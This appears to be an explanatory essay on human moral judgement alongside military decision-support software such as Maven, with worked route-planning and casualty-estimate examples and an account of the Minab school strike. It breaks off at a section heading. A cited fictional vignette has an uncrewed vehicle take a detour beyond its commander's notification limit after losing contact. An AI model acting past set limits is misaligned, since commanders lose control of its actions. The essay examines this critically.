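# Human moral and political judgement alongside algorithmic military recommendations

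## What the software recommends and why people are said to be needed

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person may accept, change or reject. The action may be a strike on a particular vehicle, a route for a supply convoy or a plan for a whole operation. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software in general to the 1970s. Early versions followed decision trees that programmers wrote by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and some contain large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

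At least formally, a person makes the final decision on what such a system recommends, and many officers, lawyers and scholars hold that a person must. They usually argue that the software can search and calculate but does not capture how much a civilian's death or an offended ally should matter, so people have to judge that. Whether this argument holds depends on what the software computes and how people use it.

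### From sensor to ranked option

The US military's Maven Smart System is an unusually well documented case. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and its main builder is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, pieces together how the system works from public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by Katrina Manson.

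In 2024 the US command for the Middle East ran a version of Maven that drew on 179 data sources. The inputs to such a system can range from drone video and radar to intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search the live video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. Once an operator picks a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the assets that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the operator compares these options on time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which are complete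 options for carrying out a mission.

Some of these outputs describe the world and others give advice. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives an example of each. In the first, the software classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. In the second, it reports with 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank posing a threat, and adds that the best course of action is to hit it with long-range artillery. The 85 per cent comes from data, but calling an option "best" also requires a formula for scoring the options, usually called the objective function. If the formula includes fuel and time, "best" means fast and fuel-efficient.

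### Where the autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon doesn't need a person to approve its targets. In the United States, such weapons are governed by the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated by a person, it can select and engage targets with no further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the American mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances.

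Maven is on the advisory side of this line, and the directive barely addresses it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the rules do not cover software that generates target recommendations or ranked courses of action. By July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and Just Security urged the Pentagon to include these advisory uses.

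Whether a weapon is autonomous is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can complete an entire mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security attributes that approval step to both the system's design and standard operating procedure, and concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its technical capacity and the choice to let it act alone. It therefore matters what the operator contributes when approving a target.

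### How far the system has spread

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The following month, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO allies also use it. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a permanent line in the defence budget, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. Maven is also used in logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so not all of its users pick targets.

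Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools in that war synthesised intelligence, helped to prioritise targets and built strike packages. These figures count strikes and don't show how many recommendations people rejected, which would be the most useful number to have.

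The best-known figure on staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. However, the Iraq cell worked in a war, while Scarlet Dragon is an exercise that begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets, with no civilians nearby. The comparison also covers only efficiency, not how often either cell chose wrongly.

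Much of the work of the other 1,980 people may have been preparing data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled in 2026 that before such software the staff spent about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. If so, the software removes drudgery, and a force could use the time saved to think harder about each target. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or quality of judgement, though nearly all the evidence it gives is about speed and output. A force could equally use the time saved to handle more targets. Army leaders told Probasco that they wanted firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If a cell of 20 divided those decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per target.

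### Prediction and judgement

The most influential account of what is left for people to do is *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the international relations scholar Jon Lindsay. It breaks any decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means using the available data to fill in missing information, whether that is what an object is or what will happen next. Judgement means deciding which outcomes are worth having. In Maven's case, the drone video is data and the yellow box is a prediction. The judgement is whether destroying the object in the box is worth the risk to the people around it, and the action is the strike.

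Standard decision theory puts the same division into a formula. For each available action *a*, with possible outcomes *o*,

score(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

where p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if one takes the action, and u(*o*) is the value of that outcome. The sum runs over all the outcomes, and the action with the highest score wins. Prediction supplies the p's and judgement supplies the u's. Better sensors and more training data sharpen the p's, and the u's stay exactly where someone put them. Goldfarb and Lindsay call defining this utility function the consummate act of judgement. For a military it means stating what an operation is supposed to achieve and what it must not do, the second of which soldiers know as rules of engagement.

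Their economic claim is that prediction and judgement are complements, goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which on this view increases the need for judgement. If software lets a staff find a thousand possible targets a day instead of ten, the staff has a hundred times as many occasions to ask whether a target is worth striking.

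Goldfarb and Lindsay make an exception for cases where people can specify the judgement in advance. One judgement can then serve for many cases, and the machine can act alone. In their medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a program that diagnoses correctly has more or less finished the job. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor has to judge each time.

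Whether a task suits automation therefore depends on how good the data are and how settled the judgement is. Goldfarb and Lindsay lay out the combinations in a grid:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

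A 2022 Georgia Tech news release about the two scholars' work gives the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks as an example of the easy case. The maps and traffic data are abundant and reliable, and everyone agrees that the trucks are there to carry ore.

War tends to lack both good data and clear judgement. An enemy hides, lies and changes its habits once it learns what the software looks for. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with weather forecasting, where instruments record the same phenomenon every day and physical laws govern it, yet predictions are reliable only about a week ahead. Predicting an enemy's next move is more like predicting an opponent's in rock, paper, scissors, and more data will not remove the uncertainty. Judgement is unsettled too, because allies and ministers often disagree about what a war is for and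 how much harm it justifies. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that these two conditions, which make machine prediction useful in commerce, may be missing in war, and that reliance on AI will make people more important there.

The model dates from 2020 and treats AI as a prediction machine, but a course of action drafted by a language model already reflects some choice about what to aim for. A CSIS essay therefore predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will blur. Judgement may also become more valuable without officers having more of it to give or exercising it well, which seems a more serious problem. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves cite a vast literature in political psychology on the obstacles to clear judgement, and they add that life-and-death stakes make it harder still.

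### What the law asks of the person

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, bear on every recommendation to attack.

- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attacker must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
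- Precautions: those who plan and carry out attacks must do everything feasible to avoid harming civilians, or at least to keep that harm low. This includes assessing the information available from all sources.

Software can help with the factual side of all three, such as whether a truck carries rockets or how many people live on a street, but no sensor reading can settle what counts as "excessive". The ICRC holds that people must make these legal determinations, and that a technical indicator can inform such a decision but cannot replace it. It also accepts that good software may help a commander comply with the law, because the duty to take precautions is partly a duty to be well informed.

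### The argument in four premises

Economists usually make one part of the case for human judgement, and lawyers make another. The following is a reconstruction of the whole case.

1. A recommendation depends on the system's objective function. Change what the formula counts, or the weight it gives to each consideration, and a different option may come out on top.
2. That function omits moral and political costs, or misprices them.
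3. People can supply what is missing.
4. The people who review recommendations have the time to do so, and the standing to refuse.

From these it would follow that human judgement is necessary if forces are to use such systems acceptably.

Premise 1 is nearly a truism for software that ranks options by a formula. Language models complicate it a little because nobody wrote down a formula for how they rank plans, but something still determines their rankings, and an operator may find it harder to inspect. Premise 2 is a factual claim about particular systems, and there is little public evidence about Maven. The demonstrations show time, distance and fuel. CSIS reports that the same interface also includes the location of civilian populations, but it is unclear whether their presence lowers an option's ranking or is only shown on the map. Leaving civilians out of the ranking is not necessarily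 a mistake if a separate procedure deals with civilian harm before anyone fires.

People who defend human control tend to focus on what the software omits and take premises 3 and 4 for granted. This is odd, because both are testable claims about human performance. Premise 4 is also hard to reconcile with the reason armies buy the software, which is speed. The ICRC warns that when a system merges many analytical steps into one output, the user may only be able to accept or reject a finished plan. It also warns that automation bias (relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants) makes acceptance more likely.

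The word "necessary" in the conclusion has two meanings, and writers on the subject switch between them without saying so. In the first, human judgement is necessary for good results, because without it more of the wrong people die, or a strike wins the engagement but loses an ally. Probasco and colleagues partly use this meaning when they call humans the last line of defence against misuse of these systems. Evidence could overturn this claim, for example by showing that human reviewers make the recommendations worse.

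In the other sense, human judgement is necessary so that someone is answerable. The ICRC holds that individuals and their commanders are responsible for legal determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. A better algorithm would not change this, because even a perfectly accurate program could not answer to a court or to the relatives of the person killed. The ICRC concedes that complex software may make it harder in practice to hold any individual criminally responsible.

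Being answerable for an attack is different from improving its results. An officer who signs a target list without reading it is answerable for the strikes but has done nothing to improve them, and an analyst who catches a mislabelled school can greatly improve the result without having any formal responsibility for the attack. The four premises, if true, support only the claim about results. The claim about answerability needs a separate argument, and it could be true even if premise 3 is false.

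## A worked example: choosing a route through a civilian corridor

A route planner is a good test of the claim that a recommendation depends on the objective function, because a reader can work out the scores by hand. Suppose a supply convoy has to cross an area that contains a civilian corridor. Such a corridor is a road, sea lane, airway or agreed passage that civilians use or that the warring parties have set aside for them. Iran Air flight 655 was in such an airway when an American warship shot it down in 1988. The convoy's quickest route runs along the corridor.

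### From map to cheapest path

The program first turns the map into a network of points and links. The points are road junctions or, in open country, the squares of a grid. Links join each point to the neighbours that a vehicle can reach from it. The program gives each link a number, such as the minutes it takes to drive, and searches for the route whose links have the smallest total.

Checking every possible route would take far too long on a map of any size. The classic shortcut is a method the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956. Each link on the map has a weight, such as its travel time. The program works outwards from the start, always taking the nearest point it hasn't yet dealt with, and records the lowest total weight found so far for reaching each point. Suppose the crossroads is 4 minutes from the depot, and the bridge is 7 minutes away by a direct track. The program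 deals with the crossroads first, finds that the bridge is only 2 minutes beyond it, and replaces the 7 with a 6. As long as no link has a negative weight, the method provably finds the route with the lowest total weight, but the proof doesn't show that whoever supplied the weights chose the right ones.

Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, describe a military planner of this kind for uncrewed ground vehicles. It divides the terrain into squares, 25 metres across in their example. The time for each link between squares is its length divided by the speed that the slope and ground allow. Each square also has a risk, which is the probability that an enemy detects the vehicle there multiplied by a figure for how bad that would be. Chances of survival multiply along a route, so two squares with a 90 per cent chance each give 81 per cent. The program therefore converts each risk into −log(1 − risk),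 which, unlike the risks themselves, can be added up along a route. The route with the lowest total has the best chance of survival.

Soares and Grilo tried the planner on a map of a Portuguese training ground with more than 46,000 points. The fastest route was 4.45 kilometres long and took just under 20 minutes, with a survival probability that rounds to zero. The safest was 13.17 kilometres long and took over two hours, with a survival probability of 36 per cent. The commander trades time against survival by setting a single number, and each route was optimal for one setting. The Portuguese Army also tried ARGUS in a field exercise, where a route it had produced loaded correctly into the control software of a real surveillance vehicle. This tested compatibility and didn't show whether the route was wise.

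Both costs fall on the force that uses the planner. *APULSE* (2025), which describes the search method behind ARGUS, defines risk as the likelihood that the enemy detects, targets or neutralises the vehicle. The planner would presumably treat a village on the route as ground cover or an obstacle. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a military planner built on language models. It tests plans in simulation and grades them on mission success, operational cost and deviation from the planned trajectory, again without accounting for civilians.

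Military route planners have no technical reason to leave out civilians, since civil route planners routinely count bystanders. *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017) routes lorries carrying hazardous materials and weighs travel time against the number of people an accident would affect. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) scores drone routes on the risk of killing people on foot or in vehicles, on property damage and on noise. The military planners above are research prototypes, and an army that adopted one would have to add a term for civilian harm or deal with that harm separately.

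### Three routes and one missing number

Suppose, then, that the convoy's planner does count civilians. All the figures in this example are invented. The program scores each route as

cost = minutes + 20 × expected own casualties + *w* × expected civilian casualties

and recommends the route with the lowest cost. An expected figure of 0.2 casualties means that ten such trips would produce two casualties on average. The weight *w* is the number of minutes' delay that counts as being as bad as one civilian casualty. Route A uses the corridor, B skirts it and C stays well away.

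| Route | Minutes | Own casualties | Civilian casualties | Cost | Cost at *w* = 0 | Cost at *w* = 20 | Cost at *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24 + 1.5*w* | **24** | 54 | 174 |
| B | 35 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 47 + 0.3*w* | 47 | **53** | 77 |
| C | 55 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 63 + 0.05*w* | 63 | 64 | **68** |

Route A scores best when *w* is below about 19.2. At that value, the penalty for A's 1.2 extra civilian casualties equals its 23-point lead over B. Route B scores best from there up to 64, and Route C scores best above 64. The roads, the enemy and the casualty estimates are the same in every case. Leaving the civilian term out of a planner has the same effect as setting *w* to zero, so it is also a choice of weight.

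At *w* = 20 a civilian counts the same as a soldier, and B is recommended because its cost is 53 and A's is 54. If an analyst lowers the estimate of civilian casualties on route A from 1.5 to 1.4, A's cost falls to 52 and A is recommended instead. Estimates of civilian casualties are rarely accurate to a tenth of a person, so at this weight the ranking of A and B is close to random. At *w* = 100 the same change would not affect the recommendation, because A's cost would still be 164, compared with 68 for C. A screen that shows only "best route: B" doesn't show whether B won by one point or by fifty.

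A British defence training card, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, describes a worse hypothetical version of this problem, in which a commander follows a recommendation based on flawed data about civilian movements. It recommends that such systems should highlight their uncertainties, quantify the risks and present alternative courses of action. For the convoy, a useful display would show the range of *w* over which each route ranks first and how close the current setting is to a value at which the recommended route changes.

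Two officers could agree that soldiers' and civilians' lives count equally and still choose different routes, because one thinks the minutes matter more. B has the lowest cost if both weights are 20, but if both are 50, the costs are 105, 80 and 77.5, and C has the lowest. The officer who puts more weight on time may have good reason to, for example if the convoy is carrying ammunition to a unit under attack, where a delay would also lead to deaths. The weight of 20 on soldiers' casualties is therefore as much a moral choice as *w*.

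### Who sets the weight

Somebody chose these numbers, even if nobody discussed them. It may have been a commander that morning, or an engineer who needed a default value to make the program run. In a case study of drone flights over a city, *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) gives the risk of deaths half the total weight, and gives property damage and societal impact a quarter each. A city council might well want to dispute those fractions, but someone who saw only the finished route wouldn't know they existed.

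A language model's choices show how much harm it tolerates, even without a written formula. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures this by averaging the expected civilian casualties from the strikes a model selects on civilian and dual-use targets in simulated conflicts. An investigator can use the average to see roughly how the model behaves, but it isn't a setting that a commander can change.

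DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), three US Air Force officers, argue in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* that commanders should set such numbers themselves. They divide the work much as Goldfarb and Lindsay do, but add a way to check the numbers. Suppose a commander gives 1,000 points for each enemy aircraft carrier destroyed and subtracts 500 for each fighter jet lost. Sinking one carrier without loss then scores 1,000, and so does sinking two carriers and losing two fighters. If the commander strongly prefers one of these outcomes, the points are wrong and the commander should change them.

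The same check works on the convoy. With *w* at 20, the commander should be indifferent between arriving 20 minutes late and causing one expected civilian casualty. Many officers who would have accepted "civilian weight: 20" on a settings page would balk at that sentence. DeWees and colleagues warn that the whole arrangement fails if institutions let machines obscure the trade-offs in their value models. They also accept that people can set the values in advance so that a system can act at machine speed. That makes it even more important for someone to read the trade-off in words before the system acts.

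### A weight, a ban or a list of routes

Setting *w* openly is one remedy. A weight covers the whole map, so it also protects people who live outside the corridor. But people find weights hard to choose. Ceyhan (2026), who works on courier scheduling at a food delivery company, points out in *ParetoChat* that even managers willing to supply numbers struggle to interpret them, because the effect of a weight depends on the units and scale of the other terms in the formula. A weight also allows a large enough time saving to outweigh any number of expected casualties. At *w* = 20, a route with three expected civilian casualties beats an otherwise identical route with none if it saves more than an hour.

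A ban on the corridor removes that possibility. The programmer deletes the corridor's links from the network, so the program can't recommend route A however much time it would save. A ban is easy to explain to a driver or a foreign ministry, and a planner can check a route against it before anyone leaves. The drawback is that B takes 15 minutes longer than A and adds 0.4 expected casualties to the force. The ban also doesn't protect civilians outside the corridor. With the corridor closed and *w* at zero, the program recommends B over C, although B has six times C's expected civilian casualties.

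Some limits apply to a probability rather than a place, and these are easy to misread. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, give the example of a rule that a plan may break a limit at most 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a plan never breaks the limit in one setting but breaks it 10 per cent of the time in another, equally common one. It complies on average, but all the violations happen in the second setting. If the limit concerned civilian harm, a convoy plan could comply on average even if all the danger fell on one village out of ten.

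Bagci and colleagues then compared several ways of training a program to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator, with limits to protect aircrew, fuel reserves and closed airspace. A planner trained without the limits earned the highest score but broke one of them in 44 per cent of its test missions. A planner trained to keep its average rate of violations down could meet its target and still break the limits almost four times as often as allowed in a single scenario. Only a planner restricted to options approved by a separate risk model kept violations within 5 per cent in every scenario, and it scored about as well as the best of the other limited planners. So at least in simulation, a strict limit need not lower the score much more than a loose one.

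A strict limit can leave no acceptable route, so the designer has to decide what happens then. When Soares and Grilo set a risk ceiling that was too low for any direct path, ARGUS fell back on the two-hour route. The air-strike planner can recommend standing down. But a program that always stands down has a perfect safety record, and Bagci and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the record alone whether an acceptable plan existed.

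The third remedy is to show the commander every undominated route and let them choose. A route is undominated if no other route is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A, B and C all qualify, because A is the fastest, C is the safest for civilians, and B is faster than C and safer for civilians than A. A route that took 60 minutes with 0.5 own casualties and 0.1 civilian casualties would not qualify, because C is better on all three measures. The program can drop that route, since doing so requires no moral judgement.

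A list can also include compromises that a weighted formula would never recommend. Suppose a route D takes 46 minutes, with 0.5 own casualties and 0.2 civilian casualties. It is undominated, and a commander might reasonably prefer it to both B and C. But its cost is 56 + 0.2*w*, which is never the lowest. It comes closest at *w* = 64, where its cost is 68.8 and the lowest is 66.2. Changing the weight on soldiers doesn't make it the lowest either. A weighted sum tends to skip such compromises in favour of routes that do better on a particular measure.

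Avci, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice*, acknowledge this gap in their planner, which weighs drivers' time against the polluted air they breathe. Even routes that some weight would select are easy to miss. With 25 evenly spaced weights, the planner found an average of 2.4 routes per trip in New York. When it instead chose each new weight from the difference between two routes it had already found, the average was 4.5, though the two runs used pollution data from different times of day.

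Computing a list takes time. Avci and colleagues needed about 30 milliseconds per trip on a Miami road network of some 4,100 junctions, but they looked only for routes that were best under some weighting. Soares and Grilo tried to compute all the undominated routes on their much larger grid, but gave up because it took too long for operational use. A planner in a hurry can offer a few well-spaced routes instead. One way to do this is Ceyhan's system, in which a language model turns a request in ordinary words into settings for the optimiser and the user responds to the resulting option. In trials on real courier data, the model sometimes mistranslated what the user wanted, so Ceyhan recommends showing people the settings as well.

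In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that military doctrine should specify when systems must show alternatives, even if this slows them down. Talbert distinguishes automation bias from an earlier failure, in which the other options never reach the screen. Training officers to be sceptical won't help with this earlier failure, because they can't compare a route with others they have never seen.

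A list of routes makes the moral choice visible, though someone still has to make it. A commander who picks A over B accepts 1.2 more expected civilian casualties to save 15 minutes and avoid 0.4 expected casualties among the soldiers. An inquiry could ask the commander to defend that decision. For the convoy, the best arrangement is probably a ban where someone has made a promise about the corridor and a short list of routes everywhere else, with weights used only to sort the list.

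### Costs that fit no stretch of road

The convoy's formula counts only harm during the trip. Suppose a neutral state negotiated the corridor and both sides promised to keep military traffic out of it. At three in the morning the road is empty, so expected civilian casualties on route A are zero and its score is 24 whatever the civilian weight *w*. The formula now recommends route A, which would break the promise.

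The method adds up penalty points link by link, but driving a hundred metres down the corridor breaks the promise as surely as driving the whole length. A programmer could get round this by adding a fixed penalty for entering the corridor. With *w* at 20 and the road empty, any penalty above 29 points would send the convoy along route B. But the map doesn't show whether the penalty should be 29 points or 2,900. That depends on whether the other side has already broken the promise, whether anyone asked the neutral state for permission, and what else that state is being asked to do.

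The trust of aid agencies is even harder to quantify, because the damage builds up over many trips, while the planner scores each trip separately. A single convoy may do little harm, but after the tenth, the agencies may stop sending lorries. People at the far end of the corridor would then go hungry weeks later, though none of the ten calculations would have included them.

Worse, the loss of trust can make the corridor look like a better military route. If civilians avoid the road because they no longer feel safe on it, the estimate of civilian casualties falls, perhaps from 1.5 to 0.75 if half of them leave. At *w* = 20, route A's total would then be 39, well below B's. The people who left may be taking a more dangerous way round, which the convoy's planner has no reason to examine. Updating the data wouldn't correct this, because the new estimate is accurate, so someone has to notice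 why civilians are avoiding the road.

### The evacuation vignette

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people should command autonomous machines by giving them a purpose and limits, rather than control each action. They illustrate this with "Many Roads Home", a detailed fictional story that they describe as ethically focused, in which a commander uses a route planner of this sort.

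A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery at once. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy is most likely to spot the vehicle, and might draw fire onto the rest of the unit. The second runs partly under trees but may be blocked by debris. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and uses a lot of energy. For each route, the commander sees the completion time, probability of exposure and detection, energy consumption, probability of mechanical failure and estimated mission complexity.

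The commander adjusts some of the settings, compares the results, picks the partly covered route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report back if its exposure rises above nominal limits. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, so the software makes the change without requesting approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. The soldier reaches the surgeons, and Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as a success for delegation within limits.

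In several respects this is a good use of such software. The commander sees three real alternatives, can test how the trade-offs change, and states a priority in plain words. But the story includes no civilians. None of the routes passes a house or another road user, and none of the indicators measures harm to bystanders. The table of participants lists the commander, the vehicle, the medic and the wounded soldier. Danger to the rest of the unit does count, and is one reason the commander rejects the fastest route.

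The orders in the story would work badly if there were civilians nearby. The 5 per cent rule measures delay, so a detour through a crowded village that added 3 per cent would not trigger it. The order to put concealment first might even send the vehicle through the village, where walls and roofs could hide it from drones. Elsewhere, Hepworth and colleagues do say that designers should build ethical and legal factors into a machine's constraints.

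Hepworth and colleagues explain that when the vehicle loses contact, it has to relax some of the commander's constraints to achieve the mission's purpose. Relaxing a limit on delay is sensible when a soldier may be dying, but a ban on entering a civilian corridor would be pointless if the vehicle could relax it. The commander would therefore have to specify before departure which limits the vehicle may relax and which it must keep even if the casualty arrives too late.

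## How civilian harm is estimated and what the estimate misses

The convoy example used invented casualty figures. For a real strike, planners use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict how many civilians an attack will kill. People still have to judge whether that number is excessive, and a more senior commander has to decide if it is above a set limit. Neither safeguard helps much if the number is wrong. It can be wrong because a record is out of date, because nobody saw a person arrive, or because people die weeks later for lack of water or power.

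### From a target to a number

American forces plan strikes in a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that during this cycle target developers must confirm that each target is lawful and that their data on it are current, and a military lawyer at each level of command checks their work. The estimate of civilian deaths has its own steps, and software can be used in most of them.

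Planners first confirm that the target is what they think it is. For a moving target, Maven's computer vision may supply the first label. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 per cent overall for human analysts. Current models are probably better. A fixed target, such as a barracks, usually comes from a list that analysts have built over decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how people review these targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The software may therefore examine only the fixed targets that a person already doubts.

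The next step is to check the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Palantir makes a tool for this called the Collateral Concern Check, which its engineers demonstrated to Air & Space Forces Magazine for the article *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The tool always searches the no-strike list, along with any other databases the customer has connected, for civilian buildings within a circle around the proposed target. The customer also chooses how many times the check runs and the size of the circle, and a hospital just outside it won't appear.

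Planners then draw the weapon's effect radius, the distance within which its blast and fragments could kill or injure people. They can shrink this circle by choosing a smaller bomb or a fuse that detonates it underground. The calculation is mostly physics. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit group, told the magazine that AI could model more accurately how a weapon would damage civilian infrastructure, and better account for terrain and local building materials.

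The fourth step is to find every civilian building inside the circle. If there are none, the work can usually stop. Another Palantir program, Target Workbench, can search material that a hurried staff would not have time to review, such as aid workers' reports, news photographs and social media posts. It can also mark civilians who are passing through. The user confirms or rejects each detection, and later checks can include the confirmed ones.

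The last two steps are arithmetic. Planners apply population figures for the time of day and estimate how many of the people present would die:

expected deaths = Σ floor area × people per square metre at that hour × share killed

The sum covers the civilian buildings in the circle. Suppose the target is a weapons store and the circle also contains a block of flats and a school. The figures are again invented.

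| Building | Floor area in circle | People per 100 m² by day | People per 100 m² by night | Share killed | Deaths by day | Deaths by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 1,000 m² | 1 | 3 | 20% | 2 | 6 |
| School | 600 m² | 20 | 0 | 20% | 24 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **26** | **6** |

A planner who sees these totals will attack at night. Now suppose the school building once belonged to the weapons store, and the target record still lists it as part of the store. The school's row disappears, because nobody expects civilians in a military storeroom. The totals become 2 by day and 6 by night, so the planner attacks by day, when 120 children are in class. Far more than a fifth of them would die, because the building is now a target.

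Software can refine every term in the formula. Phone-location data, for example, could supplement the standard population figures with signs of who is there that day. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, March 2026) describes machine-learning tools that combine population density, the location of infrastructure and different impact scenarios into a range of probable harm. It adds that little is publicly documented about the military uses and technical settings of these tools. None of these refinements would help the children in the example unless the software also checked whether the building was labelled correctly.

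### The school at Minab

A mistaken label like this has occurred in a real war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American attack destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted pink and blue.

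That morning, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to fetch their children early. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were present. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the provincial governor put the time of the strike at about 10:45. The newspaper later carried an Associated Press (AP) reconstruction, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), which found that munitions had hit at least five buildings in the compound. The AP could not establish how many hit the school. Just Security reports three missiles, the second of which hit the prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils after the first.

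Counts of the dead differ. Doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the day and warned that this was probably too low. In March, Iranian officials gave a figure of at least 175. Iranian state media later reported 168. The AP gives that as the total, while CNN gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, spent months working from open sources and identified 157 victims: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. This range is the best supported because it starts from named individuals, though many families were afraid to talk.

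The wrong label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the American military. Its target data still listed the school as a military building, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings of the military's investigation. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used those data to produce the coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery. An analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, a US official told the AP, but the people developing targets didn't know. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators found two central failures: the analyst's note was missed, and computer systems did not exchange information.

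Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026) that important databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

A commander with excellent moral judgement could have approved this strike. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected minimal harm to civilians, which would make the attack look proportionate. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the failure came earlier, when the use of outdated intelligence breached the duty to take all feasible precautions. The argument that people must supply the values missing from the software is therefore incomplete.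 Everyone involved may have agreed that a school full of children must not be attacked, but this did not help because they did not know the building was a school.

### What is known about the software's part

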